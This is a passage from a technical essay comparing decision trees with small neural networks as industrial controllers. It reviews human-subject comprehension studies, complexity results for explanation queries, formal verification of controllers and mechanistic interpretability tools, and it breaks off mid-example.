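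In the experiment on size, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. People took about one second longer for each additional line, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. A second experiment introduced new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules could refer to, and people took about six seconds longer for each one. Neither change significantly affected accuracy.

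Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the added complexity slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so their result describes people who could already handle logical rules. An operator under time pressure might make the mistakes that these participants avoided by taking longer.

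People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a combination of conditions had a name and a single definition than when each rule spelled the combination out. The researchers had expected the opposite. This may matter for decision diagrams and networks, which are compact partly because they reuse shared parts. If looking up a definition takes longer than reading it again in place, the shorter model could be slower to use. But the rule sets were tiny, and avoiding such a delay would not justify reading 184,756 copies of the same test.

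As in Slack and colleagues' experiment, people had particular difficulty predicting the effects of small changes. In the experiment on size, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a different symptom would change the result than to work out a recommendation, and they were less accurate. Even with rules, people find predicting a change much harder than following a decision, though those who write about trees and rules often treat the two as nearly the same skill.

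The layout of a tree's branches matters too. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with rules and decision tables. The researchers favoured "single-hit" tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence, and the tables did best.

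Each branch of a tree can become one entry in a single-hit table, because a tree's branches never overlap. A table can therefore give the same answers as the tree and still be easier to use. This advantage probably shrinks as the tree grows. A table made from a million-leaf tree might have a million entries, and without the tree's tests the reader would need another way to find the right one.

### Missing an error in a clear model

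An operator who follows a model correctly might still fail to notice that its answer is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature.

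Some participants saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see how much the model added for each feature, and for others the model was a black box. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see inside the two-feature model guessed best, as the researchers expected. Those who could see inside the eight-feature model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw only a black box. A model with eight weights is very small compared with a large decision tree or even a small neural network, but seeing those weights still hindered participants.

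The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. On ordinary apartments, people who could see inside the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although the model was usually more accurate than they were.

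Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model were no worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People with a clear model again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

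The participants were laypeople using a linear model, so the results may not carry over to engineers or to trees. But similar situations occur in control rooms. An operator who checks that the pump controller applied its branch correctly may not notice that the level sensor reads 9 m in a tank 5 m high. A separate warning about unusual readings could help more than showing the branch in greater detail.

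The researchers found by reading the model that it put too much weight on bathrooms, and they built the one-bedroom apartment to exploit this fault. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A clear model therefore helped people who studied it in advance for weaknesses, but hindered people who used it for one case after another. An infrastructure operator may need both kinds of work, but probably not on the same screen or from the same person.

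### When simple models were no easier to understand

For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people with experience in education and 168 with experience in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

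Each participant worked with one model that researchers usually call interpretable, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Everyone received a general description of their model, including how important each input was overall. Some participants also saw a SHAP diagram, which shows how much each input contributed to a particular prediction.

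Bell and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's answer for one student or house, and then name the input most important to the model overall. They found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on either task. Participants predicted the answer most successfully with a random forest, and they described the interpretable models as more confusing.

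This result seems to contradict Slack and colleagues because the two experiments measured different abilities. In the earlier experiment, the inputs were meaningless letters, so participants could find the answer only by carrying out the steps. But a teacher who learns that past failures matter most can guess that a student with several failures is at risk, without knowing how a forest works. Bell and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

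Common sense helps most when the model behaves as people expect, which is also when an operator least needs an explanation. Someone who knows that demand matters can guess that the pump runs fast on a hot evening, but that knowledge would not help them find the rare state in which the controller shuts the pump down for no good reason.

Participants did worst with the trees when they had to name the most important input. They tended to choose the input tested at the root or one near the end of a branch, although they had been told which inputs mattered most. McTavish and colleagues showed that the order of tests can be arbitrary, so an input's position in a tree diagram can mislead readers about its importance. This mistake would be more serious in a large tree, where the root is one of a million tests but the only one that every reader sees.

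Bell and colleagues' results are less conclusive than they appear. Each person made only one prediction per model, and finding no difference between the models does not show that they were equally easy to understand. The researchers also admit that the question about the most important input confused some people, because it came with the details of a particular student or house but was about the whole model. Neither black box was a neural network, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with a small one.

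Ringer's statement that studies with human subjects have consistently favoured trees is therefore too strong. Slack and colleagues' results support the statement for two tasks, following a decision and predicting the effect of a small change. But Huysmans and colleagues' students did better with tables than with trees, and Bell and colleagues' participants did no better with trees than with much larger forests.

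### Recent experiments with controllers

*ReShap* (2026) describes a study that gave 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game MsPacman and asked them to work out which action it would choose in situations from the game. The researchers recorded how long people took, how often they were right and how much they trusted the tree. They used only one game and one model to keep the task manageable, so the study can't show whether a network would have been harder to follow.

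In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people decided whether to take a digital assistant's advice about a route. One type of explanation highlighted the branch of a decision tree that led to the advice. Participants were supposed to reject the advice if the branch included a "red herring", such as rush-hour traffic, in addition to relevant factors such as obstacles and the way to the destination.

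Judging the reasons for a decision is closer to what an operator does than reproducing the decision is. But Izza and colleagues found many redundant tests in decision trees, so an operator who rejected every branch with an irrelevant test could reject many good decisions from a large trained tree, unless software had removed those tests first.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests whether laypeople can learn to use a tool that lets them ask questions about a trained agent's behaviour instead of reading the model.

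None of these experiments compares a very large tree with a small network, and none tests plant or grid operators. The results that favor trees involve trees small enough to display, and the evidence against networks comes from people who were seeing one for the first time.

An experiment could fairly compare trees and perceptrons using the rule that trips a station when at least 11 of 21 sensors read high, because a tree with 705,432 leaves and a perceptron with 22 numbers give the same answer in every state. One group of operators could step through the tree on a screen that shows one test at a time, and another could use the perceptron. Both groups would probably follow single decisions easily, since the tree needs at most 21 tests and the perceptron only requires counting. Researchers could then ask whether the pumps can ever keep running with 12 sensors high. Operators who understood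 the perceptron could answer at once, while those who had followed a dozen branches of the tree might still not realise that the rule depends only on how many sensors read high.

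## Which questions can software answer about each model, and at what cost?

Software can sometimes answer questions about a controller that an operator can't answer by reading it. For example, an operator might ask whether the tree that trips a station when at least 11 of 21 sensors read high can ever keep the pumps running with 12 sensors high. A program can check all 705,432 leaves and count the low readings on every branch that lets the pumps run. Each of these branches has 11 low readings, so at most 10 sensors can be high, and the answer is no. This is a simple case of formal verification, which means using software to prove that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a range.

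Barceló and colleagues define one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if computers can answer that question about its models with fundamentally less work. The definition measures work for a program rather than for a human reader, and they do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. They wanted to know whether it agrees with the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than networks.

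### What makes a question hard for a computer

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is two, doubling the size roughly quadruples the number of steps. Exponential growth is much faster, because adding one input or unit to a model can double the number of steps.

NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time, but nobody has found one, and most researchers think none exists. In a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a counterexample but may take much longer to show that none exists. In a #P-complete problem, the program must count the solutions,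 which researchers believe is harder still.

Barceló and colleagues studied four questions about models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no answer:

- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip the answer?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason for the answer?
- Is a given set of input values a sufficient reason?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to "yes"?

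| Question | Trees | Perceptrons (one unit) | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | harder than NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting outcomes | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Harder than NP-complete" means the problem would probably remain hard even for a program that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step. The column for trees also covers the decision diagrams described earlier.

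The table supports the common belief about trees and networks with hidden layers, since all four questions are easier to answer for trees. The comparison between trees and perceptrons is less clear, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for a perceptron but counting outcomes is easier for a tree.

### Finding the smallest change in a tree

Suppose a tree with three yes/no inputs decides whether a pump runs:

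1. Is an alarm active? If yes, off. If no, go to test 2.
2. Is the valve open? If yes, go to test 3. If no, off.
3. Does the tank have room? If yes, run. If no, off.

At the moment an alarm is active, the valve is closed and the tank has room, so the pump is off. The operator wants to know the fewest changes that would start it. A program can find out by working up from the leaves and labelling each node with the number of changes needed to reach "run" from there:

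- The "run" leaf gets 0. The "off" leaves get infinity, because no change can turn them into "run".
- Test 3 gets 0, because the tank already has room.
- Test 2 gets 1, because the valve would have to open.
- Test 1 gets 2, because the alarm would also have to clear.

The label at the root is the answer, two changes, although the branch for the current decision contains only the alarm.

At every test, the program adds 1 to the label on the branch that the current state does not take, then keeps the smaller of the two labels. It visits each node once, so the work is proportional to the tree's size. Counting the combinations that lead to "run" works similarly. Half of the combinations that reach test 3 lead to "run", so a quarter of those that reach test 2 do, and an eighth of all combinations.

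This method assumes that no branch tests the same input twice. A trained tree may test the tank level several times on one branch, so a single change in the level could satisfy several tests. The program can instead go through each leaf that gives a different answer, work out the range each reading must be in to reach that leaf, and count how many current readings fall outside those ranges. For the balanced tree with a million leaves, this takes at most about 20 million comparisons, which is still easy for a computer.

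### Why the same question is hard for a network

Suppose engineers want to fit pressure sensors at some junctions in a pipe system so that every pipe has a sensor on at least one end. A ReLU network can check a proposed layout. It has one input for each junction, which is 1 if the junction has a sensor and 0 if not. For each pipe, which runs between two junctions u and v, a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − u − v), which is 1 if neither end has a sensor and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if these units add up to less than 0.5.

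With no sensors, the answer is "no". The smallest change that flips it to "yes" is adding sensors at the smallest set of junctions that covers every pipe. Finding this set is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover, which Barceló and colleagues use in their proof. Any program that could always find the smallest change in a network quickly would also solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every other NP-complete problem.

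This network has only one hidden layer and very simple weights, so keeping a network shallow is not enough to make the question easy. Barceló and colleagues found a difference between shallow and deep networks only with a finer analysis. Under some further assumptions, that analysis ranks networks with 6 layers as more interpretable than networks with 36.

A perceptron avoids the problem because each input contributes to the total separately. The program ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the current answer and changes the strongest first. For example, if 15 of the 21 pressure sensors read high, five of them have to change before the station stops tripping. Counting the input combinations that produce each outcome is hard only when the perceptron's weights are large numbers. With small whole-number weights, a program can tally how many combinations give each possible total.

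### Questions about all states at once

The four questions concern one decision at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the analysis to questions about a model's behaviour across all states. One is to find the smallest global sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs whose values determine the answer in every state. Inputs outside this set never affect the answer, so an engineer could use the set to identify which sensors the controller does not need.

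For trees, finding the smallest reason for a single decision is NP-complete. Finding the smallest global reason takes only polynomial time, even though it must cover every state. The global question is also the easier one for networks, though it is still coNP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues explain this by proving that a model has only one minimal global reason. A program can find it by starting with all the inputs and dropping any it doesn't need, in any order. But a single decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons, and the program may have to search through them for the shortest.

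The order reverses for perceptrons, where the smallest reason for one decision is easy to find but finding the smallest global reason is coNP-complete. Suppose a station trips when a weighted sum of yes/no inputs reaches 1,000, all the weights are positive whole numbers, and one sensor has a weight of 1. That sensor can matter only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 999. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is another NP-complete problem. For this question, a perceptron with 22 numbers is therefore in the same complexity class as a deep network, even though people find its individual decisions easy to explain.

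Polynomial-time algorithms can also be slow in practice. For trees, Bassan and colleagues check a global reason by comparing pairs of leaves. If two leaves give different answers, their branches must have conflicting conditions on at least one input in the proposed set. A tree with a million leaves has about 500 billion pairs, and comparing them all at a million pairs a second would take almost six days.

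These global questions also cover only a small part of global comprehension. An engineer who knows that a controller uses the tank level and ignores the outdoor temperature still doesn't know how it uses the tank level.

### Rule lists and forests

Decision trees can be easier for software to explain than if-then rules, although the rules look at least as readable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares trees with unordered rule sets and with rule lists, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. A program can find a minimal sufficient reason for a tree's decision in polynomial time. The same task is coNP-hard for both kinds of rules, even if every rule is short.

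Rule sets can be harder to analyze than trees because rules can overlap. Suppose a station trips whenever any of its rules applies, and an engineer asks whether any state keeps the pumps running. In a tree that never tests an input twice on a branch, a program only has to look for a leaf marked "run". With rules, it has to decide whether some state breaks at least one condition of every rule, which is NP-complete for rules with three conditions. Finding a minimal reason is at least as hard, because the minimal reason is empty exactly when the model gives the same answer in every state, so a program that finds one also solves this problem.

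However, the rule set may be far smaller than the tree. The station with ten safety interlocks needs only ten rules, while its tree needs at least 59,049 leaves for the states in which the pumps run. Ordyniak and colleagues use parameterized complexity, the study of whether a hard problem becomes manageable when a particular quantity is small. They prove that explaining a rule set is manageable if it has few rules, however many conditions each rule has, so the station's ten rules should cause no difficulty.

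Ordyniak and colleagues also studied models in which many trees vote. Finding a minimal reason is hard for these models even if every tree is tiny, because the difficulty comes from combining the votes. With a fixed number of trees the task takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of trees, so the guarantee is of little use for a forest like the power-grid researchers', which has 100 trees.

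### One large tree against one small network

Theorems about classes of models describe how the work of analysis grows with model size, but they do not determine which of two particular models is easier to analyse. A tree with a million nodes needs about a million steps for the pass from the leaves to the root, and a network with 20 ReLU units may not need many more.

A network with 20 units has at most 2^20 = 1,048,576 on-off patterns. Each pattern has its own linear formula, and the states that produce it lie within linear limits, so software can check it with linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a linear formula within such limits. If each check takes a millisecond, a million of them take about 17 minutes. Checking the tree would probably take less than a second, but an engineer preparing a safety case could easily wait 17 minutes.

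The number of patterns can double with every added unit. At the same speed, going through all the patterns of the pumping-station network, which has 32 hidden units, could take 50 days. With 300 units, there can be up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

Solvers avoid most of this work by ruling out many patterns at once. For example, we know from the rule about target and shortfall that the small pump network never sets the speed below 40 percent when the tank holds at most 1 m of water. To prove this for any demand up to 60 litres per second, a solver could start with unit a. Its sum, 2 − L + 0.05 × D, lies between 1 and 5, so unit a is always on, and the solver can discard both patterns in which it is off. If unit b is off, the speed is 40 × a, which is at least 40 percent. If unit b is on, the speed is exactly 100 percent. The solver therefore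 proves the property by checking two patterns instead of four. In a larger network, fixing one unit early can eliminate millions of patterns.

As with linear regions, the limit is much lower when a network has few inputs. A network with two inputs and 300 units in a single hidden layer has at most 45,151 patterns. A station with 21 yes/no sensors has only 2,097,152 possible states, so a program can run any small network on all of them and use the results to answer all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions.

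Having few inputs also helps with the one question in the table that is hard for trees. Eight readings have only 256 subsets, so a program can test every subset and pick the smallest one that is a sufficient reason. The problem's NP-completeness matters only when there are many more inputs.

The theorems also measure the work relative to the size of each model, and the same rule can have very different sizes as a tree and as a network. For the rule with 21 sensors, software has to go through 1.4 million nodes to find the smallest change in the tree, but only has to rank 21 inputs in the perceptron. Questions about trees are easy partly because a tree already lists all the cases that software would have to search for in a network. If the list is long enough, reading it once takes more work than searching the network.

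### Verification times for trees and networks

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) compared verification times for real controllers and introduced VIPER, a widely used method for distilling a network into a tree. VIPER keeps the tree small by giving extra weight to states where a wrong action would badly hurt performance. To play Pong perfectly, it needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier method needed 7,967.

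For five random states of the game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the readings could move before the controller's action changed. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one. They then used Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, to do the same for a network that played from the same readings. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also found the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the trees.

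This is a clear advantage for trees of that size, but the time per state rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. At the same rate, a tree with a million leaves would take two to three hours per state, longer than Reluplex took for four of the five. Better software could eliminate most of that time. Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program for every leaf with a different action, but each leaf covers a simple range of every reading, so a few subtractions would give the distance to it.

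*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* objects to this kind of comparison because the programs that verify trees are very different from those that verify networks. A difference in verification time may reflect the quality of the software as much as the type of model. The networks and trees in Bastani and colleagues' experiment were also trained differently, so they weren't two versions of the same controller.

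These researchers therefore tested only networks, with a single solver, when they measured verification times themselves. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state within certain limits leads to an action within certain limits. For a simulated spacecraft, such a question might be whether the controller ever pushes the craft towards the ground when it is already close. They counted only cases where the solver proved that no such state exists, because an engineer would want this answer about a dangerous action. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. This supports keeping a network small, but it doesn't show how a tree would compare.

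Verification can find failures that testing misses. Bastani and colleagues also distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle must keep it from passing the fourth side. The tree played perfectly in tests. The verification software then checked whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would prove that the tree never loses. It found a case in which the ball starts near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past it.

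The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose an obviously poor action. They added one test at the root to correct it, reran the software and obtained a proof in under 5 seconds. The original network did not fail in this case, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

### Aircraft collision networks and newer solvers

The best-known test of network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a very large table of advice with something more compact, so researchers trained 45 neural networks. Each network takes five readings, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options, such as turning left or right. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers and 13,000 weights.

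By a simple count, verifying one of these networks could take about 10^90 checks. But in 2017 researchers used Reluplex to prove or refute a range of safety properties for them, though some proofs took hours and a few attempts ran out of time. Software can therefore answer many questions about a network with 300 units, although nobody can tell in advance how long a particular proof will take.

Verification tools have advanced since Bastani and colleagues chose Reluplex, and an annual competition now compares the leading ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before they saw the final problems. *The 7th International Verification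 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next round, which again compared tools by speed and by the size of problem they could handle.

Past rounds of the competition have included image classifiers with millions of weights. However, the properties to be proved mostly concern small changes to a single image, which lets a solver fix many units as on or off from the start. A plant engineer will usually want a proof that covers a wide range of levels and demands, and such a proof can be harder to find even for a much smaller network. The competition compares network verifiers only with each other, so its results don't show whether trees are easier to verify.

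### Proving safety over time

The proofs about ACAS Xu and robustness each concern a single decision. Proving that a water tank can never run dry means following thousands of decisions in a row, so the software needs a model of the tank system as well as the controller.

One common method is reachability analysis. The software starts with a set of possible states, works out which actions the controller would take in them, and uses the plant model to calculate where those actions lead. It then repeats the process from the new set. If no set includes a dangerous state, the controller is safe for the number of steps computed.

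Suppose the tank level is between 1.9 and 2.1 m and demand is between 29 and 31 litres per second. The pump tree has thresholds at 2 m and 30 litres per second, so the software must split this small set into three parts, with pump speeds of 100, 60 and 30 percent, and follow each part separately. Over the same set, the pump network uses a single linear formula and the pump speed varies only between 54 and 66 percent, so the software doesn't need to split it.

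Schilling, Lukina and colleagues make this point in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). Networks usually give similar actions for similar states, which helps this kind of analysis, but a tree can give very different actions. In the worst case, each decision multiplies the number of sets by the number of leaves, so the pump tree, with only four leaves, could produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 sets after ten decisions.

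Schilling and colleagues also prove that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no program can give the right answer for every tree and plant. It is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed. Such problems need only polynomial memory, but researchers believe they can take even longer to solve than NP-complete ones. Both results hold even for a plant so simple that each action moves the state in the same way wherever it is. Networks in a feedback loop can also carry out any computation, so their long-term behaviour is undecidable too. The theoretical advantage of trees for single decisions therefore does not extend to unlimited time.

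Individual trees can still be easy to verify. Schilling and colleagues proved that a five-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever, because their software reached a point at which further steps produced no new states. They also verified a 177-node tree that flies a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) along a safe corridor, and they report times of both 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes for this proof. An earlier team had verified the network that this tree imitates, but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree took less time to verify, though the two teams used different software.

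Schilling and colleagues also treat time as continuous, which matters for real industrial equipment. A controller that reads its sensors once a minute might measure a safe pressure every time, even though the pressure exceeds the limit for a few seconds between readings. An analysis that checks only the times when the controller makes a decision would not detect this.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares software that writes all the steps as one large logical formula with software that works through a few steps at a time. The second approach is often more manageable, but small errors in the calculated sets build up, so the sets may include states that the plant can never reach.

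*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies a method developed for neural network controllers to groups of decision trees. The method simplifies the problem by treating states with the same yes/no properties as one. Even with this shared method, a comparison with the earlier network results would mix the effects of the model and the software, because the researchers replaced the solver with one made for trees.

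### How far the proofs reach

Bastani and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a cart, but their proof covers only the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested six controllers for a similar task, with depths between 3 and 10 and nearly perfect average scores. All six passed the ten-step check, but the software could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one controller, it could prove safety for only 27 steps.

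A proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the software slightly overestimates the set of reachable states. But König and colleagues found real failures in two of the six controllers. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test with 1,000 random starts would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure in it.

They then used the failed proofs to improve the trees. Their program traces the dangerous states back to earlier ones and starts half of the new training runs from those earlier states. For the cart and pole, this raised the average length of the proof from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, although the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In 40 of 48 runs, the software ran out of memory before it could extend the proof further. On a version of MountainCar with a limit of 200 steps, the method produced a tree that provably succeeds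 from every permitted start in 53 of 60 runs. The same procedure without the traced states did so in 46.

These tasks have at most four readings, and their trees are tiny next to one with a million leaves. König and colleagues report that the work grows with the number of readings and the size of the tree. A proof also applies only to the plant model, so a wrong figure for the tank's size or the pump's power could make it worthless.

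A tree's simple thresholds still help with proofs over time, because a test on one reading divides a range of states exactly into two smaller ranges. A network's boundaries are usually slanted and harder to follow. But each threshold that separates two different actions also gives the software another set to track. In Schilling and colleagues' experience, the number of these splits matters more than the size of the tree, since many leaves may share an action and some may never be used. A million-leaf controller that keeps its tank's level far from any threshold where the action changes could be easier to verify than the four-leaf pump tree in a tank whose level hovers around 2 m.

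## How far can a small network be understood with interpretability tools?

Someone can have a proof that a controller never does a certain dangerous thing without knowing how the controller works. Interpretability tools are meant to help people understand how it works. If the tools are good enough, an engineer might understand a 484-parameter network as well as someone reading a decision tree understands the tree. The simplest tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. More ambitious tools, from the field of mechanistic interpretability, use a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out the algorithm it carries out.

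### Response plots

A response plot shows how the output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For the pump network at a demand of 30 litres per second, the line is flat at 100 percent up to a water level of 1 m, then slopes down to zero at 3.5 m. An operator can read this without knowing what a ReLU is. Since the network has only two inputs, one colour map of the output across level and demand would show its whole behaviour.

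The pumping-station network has eight readings, which form 28 pairs, and a colour map of one pair holds for only one setting of the other six. If each of those six has five typical values, there are 15,625 settings for each pair and 437,500 maps in all. Engineers therefore often plot the average output over many settings, but averaging can hide an effect that depends on another reading. Suppose higher demand speeds up a pump when a valve is open and slows it by the same amount when the valve is closed. If the valve is open half the time, the averaged line is flat, and demand seems to have no effect.

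A plot can also miss a narrow fault. If the pump stops only when the level is between 2.42 and 2.46 m, a plot with a point every 10 cm won't show it. A tree's thresholds list every level at which its answer can change, so software can put a point in each interval. For a network, software has to calculate from the weights where the line bends.

Response plots work for any model, so they help readers of a huge tree as much as readers of a network.

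### Attribution scores

Attribution scores divide the credit for one decision among the inputs. The best known are Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP diagrams in Bell and colleagues' experiment. They compare the current state with a baseline. Suppose the pump network runs at 100 percent with 1 m of water and a demand of 40 litres per second, and the baseline is 3 m and 30 litres per second, where the speed is 20 percent. The scores share out the difference of 80 points by changing one input at a time:

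- If the level changes first, the speed rises from 20 to 100, and the change in demand then adds nothing.
- If demand changes first, the speed rises from 20 to 40, and the change in level adds the other 60.

Averaging over the two orders gives the level 70 points and demand 10, but these scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a tank at 5 m with no demand, where the pump is off, the level still gets 70 points but demand gets 30. The operator can't tell from either set of scores that the pump is at its maximum, where a small change in either input would make no difference.

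With eight inputs, a program has to get the network's output for 256 combinations of changed and unchanged inputs, which takes only a moment. Each added input doubles the work, so for models with many inputs, programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of the combinations.

This shortcut is unnecessary for trees. The common version of the scores replaces the single baseline with an average over many states, so computing them requires the model's average output when some inputs are fixed. If the inputs vary independently, one pass from a tree's leaves to its root gives this average, and known algorithms combine such averages into exact scores in polynomial time. For a model with yes/no inputs and answers, the average is the share of combinations that lead to "yes". Barceló and colleagues' results on counting outcomes therefore imply that computing this average exactly is hard for perceptrons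 and networks.

### A network that adds on a circle

In the best-known success of mechanistic interpretability on a small model, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with 512 hidden ReLU units. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, which is tiny for a transformer but far more than the pumping-station network has.

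The algorithm resembles a clock with 113 hours:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, and 50 becomes 50/113.
2. Add the angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is 150/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 37/113.
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by c/113 and take the cosine of the remaining angle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 37.

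On this clock, the wrong answers 36 and 38 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network uses five clocks at once, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as this one. Different wrong answers score highly on each clock, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights that convert each number into internal signals. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength. Later layers used five of these. The weights leading to the outputs consisted almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies, and 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a simple formula involving only one of the five.

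Such patterns might be a side effect of some other mechanism, so the researchers also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, a measure of the network's error. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas increased the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

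Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", though they don't say how many hours. Their task also had a tidy mathematical structure, which a pump controller's task may lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes this kind of network as the setting where researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism as it forms during training.

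### Modules in control networks

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, studied controllers much closer in size to the pumping-station network. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units and moved an agent around a small grid, for example to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. They gave every unit a position on an imaginary map and penalised weights during training, especially those between distant units. This removed roughly 90 percent or more of the parameters. Software could then divide the remaining network into modules, which are groups of units with few connections to other groups. Each module handled movement along one axis.

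To test this, Soligo and colleagues set all the parameters in a module to −50. In one network, forward and backward moves became 83 percent less frequent. This alone is weak evidence, because large negative weights leading to an action would probably suppress it whatever the module normally did. The stronger evidence is that in the tasks with obstacles, the rest of the network still steered safely, and the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise.

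A pumping station might similarly have one module for each pump. An engineer could then see which readings affect which pump, but not the level at which a pump starts. Dividing the network into modules lowered average success by 11 to 13 percent in the tasks with obstacles, but by only 0.8 percent in a third task.

The method exposed a fault in a controller for Pong. After training with the penalty, the network still had strong connections to the input for the opponent's position. That position was informative only because the game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the controller was unreliable against an opponent with a different strategy. Soligo and colleagues removed the input and retrained the network, with little loss of performance.

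### Why a network with few weights can be hard to read

A small network has few units, so training may give one unit several purposes. Suppose a pumping station has a burst-main alarm x and a power-failure alarm y, each 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A single hidden unit h can carry both:

- h = max(0, x + 3 × y)
- power-failure signal = max(0, h − 2)
- burst-main signal = max(0, h − 3 × power-failure signal)

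This works as long as the alarms are never active together. If both are active, h is 4, the power-failure signal is 2 and the burst-main signal is 0, so the controller doesn't respond to the burst main. An engineer who examined h would find that it stands for two unrelated events, but one who only tested the alarms separately would miss the fault. A larger network could give each alarm its own unit and would be easier to understand.

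Networks that behave identically can also work differently. The original pump network measures a shortfall of water and converts it into speed. This one gives exactly the same speed in every state:

- c = max(0, 0.5 + L − 0.05 × D)
- d = max(0, −2 + L − 0.05 × D)
- speed = 100 − 40 × c + 40 × d

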